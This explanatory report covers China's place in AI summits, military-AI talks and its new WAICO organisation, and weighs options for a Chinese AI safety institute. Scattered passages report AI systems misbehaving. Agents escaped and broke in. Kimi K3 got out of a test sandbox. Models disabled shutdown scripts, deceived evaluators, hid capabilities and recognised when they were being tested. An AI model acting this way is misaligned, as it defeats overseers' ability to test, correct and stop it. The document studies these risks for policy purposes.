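# China in international AI safety talks, and its options for a national AI safety institute

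## What is an AI safety institute, and who handles AI safety in China?

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed body that studies and tests advanced artificial intelligence for serious risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and several other governments followed. China develops some of the world's most capable AI models but has no single such institute. Ministries, a standards committee, state-backed laboratories and universities divide the work. Since February 2025, a coalition of such institutions, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), has presented itself abroad as the Chinese counterpart to the institutes. The work these bodies already do largely determines what China can offer in international talks on AI safety and what it would gain from a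 national institute.

### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, was one of them in September 2026 but probably will not be in a couple of years. Some Chinese experts use a broader definition. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a group largely from Chinese universities and companies, also counts top specialised models, as well as the robots and AI agents that developers build on frontier models. (An agent is a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human involvement.) The paper sets no threshold for computing power or model size. Under its definition, an institute for frontier AI would examine robots as well as chatbots.

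An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold. A tester might give a model a simulated company network and record how many steps of a break-in it completes. Pre-release testing is evaluation done before the public can use or download the model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that such tests have become less dependable because models more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed until after release.

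A standard is a published document of agreed requirements or methods. One example is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a Chinese national standard for chatbots and similar services. It calls for companies to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and to ensure that at least 90 percent of the sampled answers contain none of 31 listed risks. An evaluation is the act of running the test that the standard describes.

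An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download. Hugging Face, a model repository, used one such model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.AI, to analyse a break-in by escaped OpenAI agents in July 2026, after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful for the job, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), China's main guidance document on AI risk, notes that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and that the developer cannot repair every copy once a flaw is found. It also criticises closed models, because outsiders can hardly audit safeguards that one company designs alone. Since nobody can recall an open-weight model, testing before release matters more for it than for a model that stays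 on its developer's servers.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop it. Bengio and colleagues define it slightly more strictly, as systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Smaller failures have already been reported. In August 2026, according to The Straits Times, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) of the British institute. TC260 describes models that kept working after a shutdown order by altering or disabling the shutdown script. People could still intervene in both cases, so neither was a full loss of control.

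### Why governments created institutes, and what the institutes do

In early 2023 the companies that built advanced models knew far more about them than any government did. Bengio and colleagues describe the resulting problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for firm proof may leave the public exposed. An AI safety institute is a way for a government to get evidence sooner, by hiring people who can test the models. *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* (All Tech Is Human) traces the idea to a taskforce on foundation models that the British government set up in April 2023. That November Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the British and American institutes made their debut. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) reports that over twenty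 countries affirmed the role of such institutes at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. An international network, through which national institutes share methods and run joint tests, held its first meeting six months later with ten members, which did not include China.

The usual account of what an institute does comes from the think tank IAPS, in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, whose researchers compared the British, American and Japanese bodies and found three core functions:

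- **Technical research and evaluation.** The British and American institutes test models for abilities that could serve an attacker, for instance in biology or hacking. They also work on better ways of testing.
- **Standards.** An institute writes guidelines and procedures for companies and other testers. In Japan and the United States this has been light work on voluntary methods, whereas in the European Union the standards feed into binding rules.
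- **International cooperation.** Institutes compare results and methods with their foreign counterparts, and act as a bridge between government, industry and scientists at home.

None of the three early institutes is a regulator. A regulator can demand information from a company, fine it or keep a product off the market. The early institutes can only tell a company or a minister that a model is dangerous, so they need companies to agree to testing. The American institute, for example, signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The EU's AI Office does have powers to enforce the law, and observers disagree about whether it counts as an institute.

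IAPS also reports that critics of the model say closeness to industry may compromise an institute's impartiality, and that an institute may duplicate the work of existing standards bodies. The second criticism is especially relevant to China, which already has an active committee writing AI safety standards and several state-backed groups running evaluations. A new institute there would have to take over work from these groups, coordinate them or find something they do not do.

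### The word anquan

Britain and the United States have recently dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes, which are now the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British change would be almost invisible in Chinese, because *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". The same word appears in the Chinese terms for "national security" (国家安全) and "cybersecurity" (网络安全), and in the usual phrase for "AI safety".

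The State Administration for Market Regulation's national standard for generative AI shows how this complicates translation. Its Chinese drafters gave it an English title that uses "security". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the American research centre which translated it, chose "safety". Its translator reasoned that the drafters mostly discuss accidents and unforeseen problems, which English speakers would call safety issues, and say less about deliberate abuse or sabotage. But the first of the 31 risks in the standard's appendix is incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system. The list also includes gender discrimination, the disclosure of trade secrets and content that contradicts common scientific knowledge. All of these fall under *anquan*, and no single English word covers them comfortably.

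English usage is not entirely consistent either. The translator classes deliberate abuse as a security matter, while Bengio and colleagues count malicious misuse as a safety matter and reserve "security" for resistance to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or the theft of a model's code. Still, an English writer has to choose one of the two words, which gives the reader a hint about the meaning, while a Chinese writer can leave it open.

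Analysts disagree about how much that ambiguity conceals. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, saw a "strong similarity" between Chinese and foreign developers' views on safeguards against catastrophic risk, and cited a safety pledge that Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024. Alex Colville objects in the China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) that 10 of the 17 signatories also contributed to the national standard, which puts political risks first. He infers that the companies' pledge on "safety and security" also puts political security first. He also asked three approved Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Two answered with stock statements about government policy and named no programme.

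Colville is right about the standard, and his test shows that political control extends to the product. But Chinese bodies also use the word *anquan* for other risks. TC260's 2026 framework lists models that deceive their evaluators, hide what they can do or refuse instructions, behaviors that also worry researchers in London and San Francisco. Under the same heading of inherent *anquan* risks, it lists export controls by "individual countries" that cut off the supply of chips and software. So a foreign reader learns very little from hearing that a Chinese model has passed a safety test unless the tester names the risks.

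### The main Chinese bodies

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet censor, also regulates AI and has the most direct power over AI products. A company must pass its review before offering a generative AI service to the public. In *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024), a survey of Chinese institutions that do the work of a safety institute, Elmgren and Guest judge that if China ever blocked a model on safety grounds, the CAC would probably make the decision. They also consider the CAC a poor partner for foreign institutes because of its role in censorship.

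The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) drafts China's cybersecurity standards and many of its AI safety standards. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it China's most influential AI standards body. TC260 is part of the national standards system, but it wrote its AI framework under the guidance of a regulator, the CAC.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees the technology industry and is interested in AI's growth as much as its risks. It supervises the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute that has tested AI products for outside companies since 2018. CAICT also manages an alliance of AI companies and research groups, which gives it considerable influence over the industry. Elmgren and Guest recommend CAICT and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory to foreign institutes as promising counterparts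 for work on evaluations. However, CAICT cannot keep a model off the market. Much of China's testing expertise is therefore under one ministry, while a separate agency has the power to stop a release. Any design for a national institute has to deal with this division.

Two other economic and scientific departments play smaller roles. The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research, and one of its vice ministers led the Chinese delegation at Bletchley Park, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, issued guidelines with the CAC in 2025 on how government offices should use large AI models, as the law firm Bird & Bird noted in *China TMT* (2025).

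The Ministry of Foreign Affairs represents China in talks between governments. It published the country's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit, and has a senior official, Sun Xiaobo, in charge of AI affairs. The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, treats AI mainly as a threat from abroad. According to The Straits Times, its minister, Chen Yixin, warned in a September 2026 article that advanced American models, including Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, might endanger the computer systems that China's essential services depend on. Chen also called for a "comprehensive security barrier" in the article, according to Hengesbaugh's *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests* (2026). If a foreign government proposes joint tests, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs may see a diplomatic opportunity while the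 Ministry of State Security sees a risk of espionage, though neither has put it in those terms.

State-backed laboratories do much of the technical work on AI safety. Shanghai AI Laboratory exists mainly to support the Chinese AI industry, but it also runs a widely used evaluation platform and has built tests of whether AI models can help people with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), funded by the city of Beijing and the science ministry, trains large models and brings Chinese and foreign safety researchers together. Peng Cheng Laboratory supplies computing power for research. Its director has written about severe risks from AI, but Elmgren and Guest think the laboratory's close links to the military make it a less suitable partner for foreign organizations.

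The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance calls itself Beijing-AISI for short, and Shanghai has a similarly named body. These names can mislead, because neither is a national institute. Both grew out of efforts by city governments in 2024.

### Official and unofficial dialogue

Chinese and foreign experts often meet without their governments. Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1, and participants can commit a state to something only in these talks. Track 2 talks are between private experts, such as scientists, scholars and retired officials. In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials also attend, but in a private capacity, so they can listen and try out ideas that their ministries have not approved.

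The Brookings Institution in Washington and a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing run one of the longer Track 2 series on AI, which had reached its tenth round by July 2024. Another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, gathers scientists mainly from China and Western countries. BAAI co-hosted its Beijing meeting, where participants discussed "catastrophic or even existential risks" from misuse and loss of control. Statements from such meetings are not binding, but they can reach decision-makers because the Chinese participants often have close ties to the state. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs and the honorary chair of Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance, has moved between official and unofficial roles for years, so it is not always easy for foreign participants to tell how far a remark reflects official views.

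## What has China signed at the international AI summits?

China signed the final declarations of the AI summits at Bletchley Park, Paris and New Delhi, three of the four that governments have held since 2023. It attended the other summit, in Seoul, but did not sign the ministers' statement there, which dealt more specifically with dangerous AI models than the other three texts did. None of the four texts is legally binding. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

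| Summit | China's representative | Did China sign? | What governments agreed | Chinese companies' pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Wu Zhaohui, vice minister of science and technology | Yes | To study severe risks together and write their own policies | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | A government delegation (Britain did not name its head) | No | To develop shared thresholds for severe risks | Zhipu signed safety commitments |
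| Paris, February 2025 | Zhang Guoqing, vice premier | Yes | To support open, inclusive and ethical AI | MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul commitments; Baidu and Lenovo joined a sustainability alliance |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Chen Jiachang, vice minister of science and technology | Yes | To cooperate on access to AI, mostly through voluntary projects | None on severe risks |

### Bletchley Park and the dispute over China's invitation

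Britain's decision to invite China divided the governing party. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, asked her successor, Rishi Sunak, to withdraw the invitation. She argued that Beijing saw AI as an instrument of state control and that Britain should be working with its allies. Sunak replied that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. Britain included Chinese officials on the first day but not in the smaller leaders' session on the second, where governments and companies discussed testing models before release.

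Wu spoke at the opening plenary, according to The Star's *UK, US, China sign AI safety pledge at UK summit* (2023), and China was among the 28 countries that agreed to the declaration along with the European Union. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and names cybersecurity, biotechnology and loss of control as particular concerns. China has signed no stronger description of AI risk at any of the four summits.

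The governments' promises were much weaker than their warnings about the risks. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in response, "collaborating as appropriate" and accepting that national approaches might differ. They set no deadline for these policies and created no body to check on them, so a government could sign without changing anything at home.

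### Why Seoul was different

The Seoul summit produced three government texts, two from leaders and one from ministers. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration on the first day, according to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2024). The same group issued an annex on the science of AI safety, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). China was not in this group, which was made up of the United States and countries friendly to it. Most of the group's members later joined the international network of institutes.

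The ministers' statement on the second day was open to more countries, so China's absence from it is more telling. Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, only Brazil, China and Ireland are missing from the list of signatories in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. According to the same notice, Chinese officials, academics and companies attended in person, and China joined that day's discussions on safety.

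The signatories agreed to work with companies and researchers to define the point at which a model's abilities would pose "severe risks" without safeguards. Their two examples were a model that could meaningfully help non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade human oversight through deception or by copying itself. They hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit. The agreement was voluntary, but a government that helps set a threshold can expect to be questioned when one of its own companies crosses it.

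China does not seem to have explained publicly why it did not sign. It may have objected to the thresholds or to the other signatories, or it may not have had a domestic position ready in time. The last possibility deserves more attention than it usually gets, because no single Chinese agency was responsible for frontier AI risks in May 2024.

### What Chinese companies promised

On the first day in Seoul, 16 companies signed a separate text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists only one Chinese signatory, Zhipu, a Beijing developer now also known as Z.ai. MLex (2025) reported that two other Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined shortly before the Paris summit. Britain added them to the list on 7 February 2025 without a public announcement.

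These commitments asked more of companies than any summit declaration has asked of governments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) preserves the full text. Each company promised to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, as appropriate, during training;
- set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how it chose them;
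- refrain from developing or deploying a model at all if safeguards could not keep the risk below those thresholds;
- publish a safety framework describing all this in time for the Paris summit.

It is hard to tell whether the Chinese signatories kept the last promise. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), a scorecard from an American campaign group, reported in November 2025 that Z.ai had published a framework and was still putting it into practice. But METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a tracker run by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed Zhipu (Z.ai's earlier name), MiniMax and 01.AI among the signatories that had not published one. The two groups may define a framework differently. By METR's account, all three companies missed the Paris deadline, as did some Western signatories, including Mistral and Inflection.

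Two major Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, had not signed the Seoul commitments by November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. But Chinese companies made a domestic pledge in December 2024, and the Carnegie Endowment found that its language was similar to that of the Seoul commitments on red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses) and on disclosing what models can do. A company that did not sign the Seoul commitments may therefore still have accepted much of their content through the domestic pledge.

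Publishing a framework does not guarantee that a company will show restraint. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes even the fuller frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as having "weak teeth", with some lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker.

In the commitments, companies agreed to take advice on their thresholds from their home governments, as appropriate. They also agreed to share details too sensitive for publication with trusted actors, such as those governments or a body the governments appoint, which matters for the question of a national institute. Anthropic could take such details to the American institute. It is less clear where Zhipu would take them, since China keeps testing and regulation in separate agencies.

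### From severe risks to development

The Korean science minister described the goals of the Seoul summit as safety, innovation and inclusion. By the Paris summit, safety had fallen well down the agenda. China and around 60 other countries signed the final statement in Paris, which called for AI that is inclusive, open, ethical and safe, according to Hong Kong's public broadcaster RTHK (2025). The United States and Britain, which had founded the first AI safety institutes, refused to sign. The state-run China Daily (2025) cited analysts who thought the American absence made China's own Global AI Governance Initiative more relevant.

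Vice Premier Zhang, who attended as President Xi Jinping's special envoy, was the most senior delegate China sent to any of the four summits. He offered to cooperate on security and to share China's achievements in AI. A group of Chinese institutions also launched CnAISDA at the summit. The newsletter Geopolitechs, whose author attended several side events, still found the official delegation low-key. Many of the Chinese participants felt that the focus had moved from safety to development. Some were shocked to hear US Vice President J.D. Vance attack European-style regulation, because they had assumed that the US and the EU agreed on AI safety.

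The shift went further in New Delhi. The official text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), is about affordable access to AI, skills, energy efficiency and economic growth, and does not contain the word "safety". A short passage on "secure and trusted AI" endorses industry-led voluntary measures. Governments called a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" "important", whereas at Bletchley they had called a deeper understanding of the risks "especially urgent".

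For most of the projects in the declaration, such as a charter on spreading access to AI, governments only agreed to "take note", which in diplomacy means acknowledging something without promising to support it. Nearly everyone accepted this wording. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that 88 countries and organisations, including China and the United States, had endorsed the text when it came out. The official list later grew to 90 countries and two organisations. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported that the companies' own commitments concerned data on how people use AI, a much weaker commitment than promising to withhold a dangerous model.

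China's contribution fitted the new agenda well. Vice Minister Chen spoke about helping developing countries build AI capacity, though he also mentioned risks that countries must face together, according to I-AIIG (2026), Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance. The institute's vice dean, Liang Zheng, had served as the Chinese expert in the working group on resilience, innovation and efficiency, and made recommendations for the summit's final documents. A colleague attended an official side event on frontier AI safety. Few other Chinese participants attended the summit because it fell over the Chinese New Year, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026).

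Each host chose its own summit's agenda, and the Trump administration had turned against AI regulation before the Paris summit, so the summits' move away from safety can't be attributed to China. China had called for more attention to development all along, and the other governments moved towards that position.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report*, which began at Bletchley, still focuses on severe risks. Governments at the summit asked the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead the review of the science that became the report. The 2026 edition had an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The published list of those that nominated someone includes China but not the United States.

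Chinese and China-based experts also took part in other roles. The senior advisers included Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu. Both are at Tsinghua University. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, was in the writing group. None of the 18 companies that reviewed the draft was Chinese, although Chinese developers publish many of the open-weight models discussed in the report.

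China nominated an expert to the panel, but this does not mean it agrees with the findings. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the content and made no policy recommendations. This arrangement probably makes it easier for China to take part, since its expert can argue about evidence without committing the government to anything.

The 2026 edition seems to have had a modest public reception in China. In *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*, a notice from a Fudan University centre on AI governance, Liu and Yuan (2026) introduced it as a follow-up to the first edition and asked whether the world had become safer since. Their interest was friendly, but both are research assistants, and the notice does not show what ministries think.

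### Military AI

The AI summits left military uses aside. A separate series of meetings, REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), began in The Hague in February 2023. There, 57 states, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, agreed a "Call to Action", according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*. The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023) described its purpose as putting responsible military AI higher on the political agenda. China endorsed the text but made clear that it would rather work through the United Nations, to which it had already submitted two proposals on military AI, as the state broadcaster CGTN (2023) reported.

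At the second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. The blueprint included a pledge to "maintain human control and involvement" in all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) focuses on this pledge, and Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* calls it the main reason for China's objection.

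Beijing itself never said so, and when asked about the summit, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning referred to China's general principles without explaining the decision, according to Fox News (2024). The head of the delegation, Ma Shengkun of the ministry's arms control department, had made requests that were all compatible with the Blueprint. According to Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), he asked major powers to use military AI prudently, respect other countries' security concerns and avoid an arms race.

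The nuclear pledge may partly explain why China refused the Blueprint, but it does not fully explain it. Two months later, China affirmed in a statement with the United States that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it could accept the principle itself. It may have objected to the Blueprint's wider wording or preferred to deal directly with Washington. In February 2026, at the third REAIM meeting in A Coruña, China declined a text that no longer included the nuclear pledge. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a security studies school in Singapore, describes the omission as unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. In 2025, all of these states, including China, voted against or abstained on a UN resolution about AI and nuclear weapons.

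The A Coruña declaration contained 20 principles. According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, governments that endorsed it affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged one another to test systems, train operators and share information about national oversight where security allowed. Only 35 of the 85 states at the meeting signed at first. The list of signatories in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), kept by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, later grew to 45 but still included neither China nor the United States.

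### Autonomous weapons

For 13 years, governments have discussed weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, mainly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. China is a party to this treaty, which restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. The treaty's expert group works by consensus, so any member can block a text. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, as its chair told a preparatory meeting recorded by the United Nations (2026). The Dutch foreign minister, whose country chaired the talks, said 128 states had reached agreement, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). China therefore did not block the report, which is weaker evidence of support than a signature.

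China has long said that it favours a ban, but on a narrow class of autonomous weapons. In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It defined these as weapons that are lethal, operate without human control throughout their mission, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and can learn in ways their makers did not expect. Few armies would want such a weapon, and a ban this narrow would leave China free to build almost everything it is likely to need, including drones that find their own targets but that an operator can call back.

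The report left the group's future mandate to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) wanted that conference to open negotiations on a new protocol that would bind the states that joined it. A mandate to negotiate needs consensus, so the United States or Russia, which have both resisted binding rules, could block it without China.

### Does China sign only texts that bind no one?

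China has signed only non-binding texts at the summits because nobody there offered it any other kind. The four AI summits and three REAIM meetings produced seven main texts open to China, all of them voluntary. China endorsed four. The United States endorsed five, refusing the Paris and A Coruña texts, so it too signed only non-binding texts.

The claim also doesn't explain China's refusals. If China signed every document that wasn't legally binding, it would have signed twice in Seoul and once in A Coruña.

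The specificity of each text better explains what China agreed to. China accepted broad statements about danger, inclusion and responsible use. It declined texts under which governments would work out thresholds for dangerous models, keep humans in control of nuclear weapons or share information about military oversight. Even a voluntary text can cause problems for Beijing if it contains a concrete standard that other governments can cite against it. Bletchley fits this pattern less well, because China accepted quite specific language there about catastrophic harm, though the actions that followed from it were vague.

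The choice of forum probably matters as well. China prefers the United Nations, where it has more allies and a larger part in the drafting, and Geopolitechs reports that the Chinese delegation saw the network of AI safety institutes as a Western attempt to set testing rules without China. But the forum alone cannot explain China's record on military AI, since China endorsed the first REAIM text and refused the next two in the same series. These explanations are reasonable guesses at best, because there are only seven texts and hardly any official explanations.

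Outside AI, China has joined binding treaties on chemical, biological and certain conventional weapons. If governments negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, China will have to either accept a legal commitment on military AI or openly refuse one.

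## What is China building through the United Nations and its own organisation?

Since 2023 China has promoted its ideas about AI at the United Nations. In July 2026 it founded an intergovernmental body in Shanghai, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Its founding treaty had 29 signatories on 16 July, and eight more countries signed by the end of the month. WAICO exists mainly to help developing countries obtain and use AI. Its members also promise to promote safe AI, but officials have announced no plans for WAICO to test models or check on its members.

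### From a statement of principles to a treaty

China began with the Global AI Governance Initiative, a national policy statement that Xi Jinping put forward in October 2023. The Government of China's *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025), a paper for a UN commission on science and technology, reprints the text. In it, Beijing gives development and security equal weight, warns of risks that are hard to foresee and asks governments to settle how to govern AI through dialogue. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, identifies two of the initiative's principles as the groundwork for WAICO: that each state is sovereign over how it uses AI, and that AI should be a global public good developed under a UN framework.

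In July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI capacity-building, which means giving countries the skills, computing power and institutions they need to use AI. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment essay, describes the resolution as connecting AI with sustainable development and national sovereignty. The Assembly adopted it by consensus, so no state forced a vote, including the United States. Such resolutions are only recommendations, but a "Group of Friends" of eighty countries and UN entities, co-chaired by China and Zambia, supports this one and runs seminars on capacity-building.

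Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025 at Shanghai's annual World AI Conference. Its thirteen points range from safety to data centres and data standards. The full text, published in Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls AI "an international public good that benefits mankind" and names the UN as the main channel for governing it. On the same day, China proposed WAICO, a new organisation outside the UN system.

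Basu called that proposal "light on logistical and administrative details". Xi promoted it to Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2025, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). In June 2026 officials in Beijing told reporters they were speeding up preparations, and CGTN presented the plan as an answer to the Global South, a loose name for the world's developing countries. A month later China had a treaty ready to sign. That is very quick for a new international organisation, which may help explain why so much about WAICO is still unclear.

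### What WAICO's members have agreed

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent organisation of governments that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is meant to promote cooperation on AI and steer the technology in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Its main organs are a Council, which takes the decisions, and a Secretariat in Shanghai, which carries them out. The Council can also set up working groups and admit non-member states and other intergovernmental organisations as observers. Any state may join. A small member's influence will depend on how the Council votes, which neither the ministry's announcement nor SESEC's summary explains.

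SESEC lists three priorities for WAICO's work:

- **Capacity-building.** Members will exchange policies, train people and do joint research, so that developing countries can get AI technology and services.
- **Matching supply and demand.** WAICO will connect countries that want AI for a particular use with those that can provide it, and will encourage members to build open-source software together.
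- **Support for the UN.** Members will help carry out the UN's development goals and its Global Digital Compact, a non-binding plan for cooperation on digital technology.

The RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, gives more prominence to technical work. It lists harmonising standards and making members' systems work together among WAICO's main functions. The work on standards could matter most for AI safety, since a common standard could cover how members test a model before they use it, though it could equally cover only data formats.

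On safety, the members aim to reduce risks and to promote AI that is safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy, which is the usual wording in such documents. None of the three priorities involves finding out whether a model can help build a weapon or escape human control, and the members have set no thresholds like those that governments discussed in Seoul in 2024. A contributor to the legal blog Völkerrechtsblog had proposed a stronger WAICO, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent and authority to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance. China and its partners instead founded something closer to a development agency that also works on standards.

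WAICO's funding is also unclear. Veronika Blablová wrote in August that little was known about it or about how the organisation would function, in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert views from the Slovak think tank CEIAS. If China pays for most of WAICO, the other members will find it harder to overrule China, whatever the voting rules are.

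Of the eight later signatories, Dominica signed on 30 July and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed the next day, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). This brought the total to 37 countries: 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe.

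The ministry and SESEC both call the signatories "members", but states normally have to ratify a treaty before it comes into force. Neither source gives a date for the agreement to take effect. The day after the ceremony, *Cina* (2026), from China's state radio broadcaster CRI, reported that China wanted WAICO fully operational as soon as possible, so it was not yet running in full. SESEC adds that the organisation was still settling its leadership.

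### What China announced in July 2026

The signing took place on the eve of the 2026 World AI Conference. Official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

Xi opened it himself on 17 July. His speech, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* ("Building a fair and reasonable system of global AI governance together") (Xi, 2026), called for open innovation, respect for cultural differences and a larger role for the UN. He also asked governments to set up laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response so that AI always stays under human control, and said that measures against loss of control must keep pace with the technology. In the same passage he asked countries to oppose the overstretching of "national security" in AI, which is how Beijing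 usually describes American export controls.

Xi then made three promises to developing countries:

- China will offer 5,000 places on AI courses over five years.
- It will build AI application centres for six regional groups: ASEAN, the Arab League, the African Union, the Latin American group CELAC, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS.
- It will help put its AI weather-warning system, Mazu, into use in 30 countries.

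The 1,000 training places offered each year amount to only seven or eight for each of the 134 countries in the G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN. That could still help a small ministry with no AI specialists, but it won't build an AI industry anywhere. Xi did not say whether any of the courses would teach people to test models.

On the same day, the National Development and Reform Commission and other departments issued an AI cooperation and development action plan. 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly digest from a Chinese research centre for industrial security, lists the plan's eight actions. They cover data, computing power, open-source software, uses of AI, training, common rules and standards, cooperation on safety governance, and AI for good.

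The chair's statement, which the People's Daily group printed beside Xi's speech, contained the conference's most specific language on safety. The chair warned that advances at the frontier could threaten finance, electricity, communications and transport, and called on the world's leading AI companies to develop models prudently, fit them with guardrails and deploy them safely. The chair also called for clear limits on what AI agents may decide, and for international crisis management and emergency response in case terrorists or criminal groups misuse AI. *全球人工智能治理趋势* ("Trends in global AI governance"; Yao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a Fudan University report for the same conference, gives a recent example of frontier capability. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in its first month of closed testing.

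But a chair's statement does not bind any delegation, and none has to sign it. None of WAICO's three priorities addresses what the chair said about frontier companies. So China was willing to raise these risks in front of a hundred delegations, but did not make them a main task of the organisation it was founding that week.

| Step | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative | October 2023 | Chinese policy statement |
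| UN resolution on AI capacity-building | July 2024 | Adopted by consensus, not legally binding |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan | July 2025 | Published, voluntary |
| WAICO's founding agreement | July 2026 | 37 countries signed by 31 July; no published date for entry into force |
| AI cooperation and development action plan | July 2026 | Published by Chinese government departments |
| Training places, regional centres and weather warnings | July 2026 | Promised; the training places are spread over five years |

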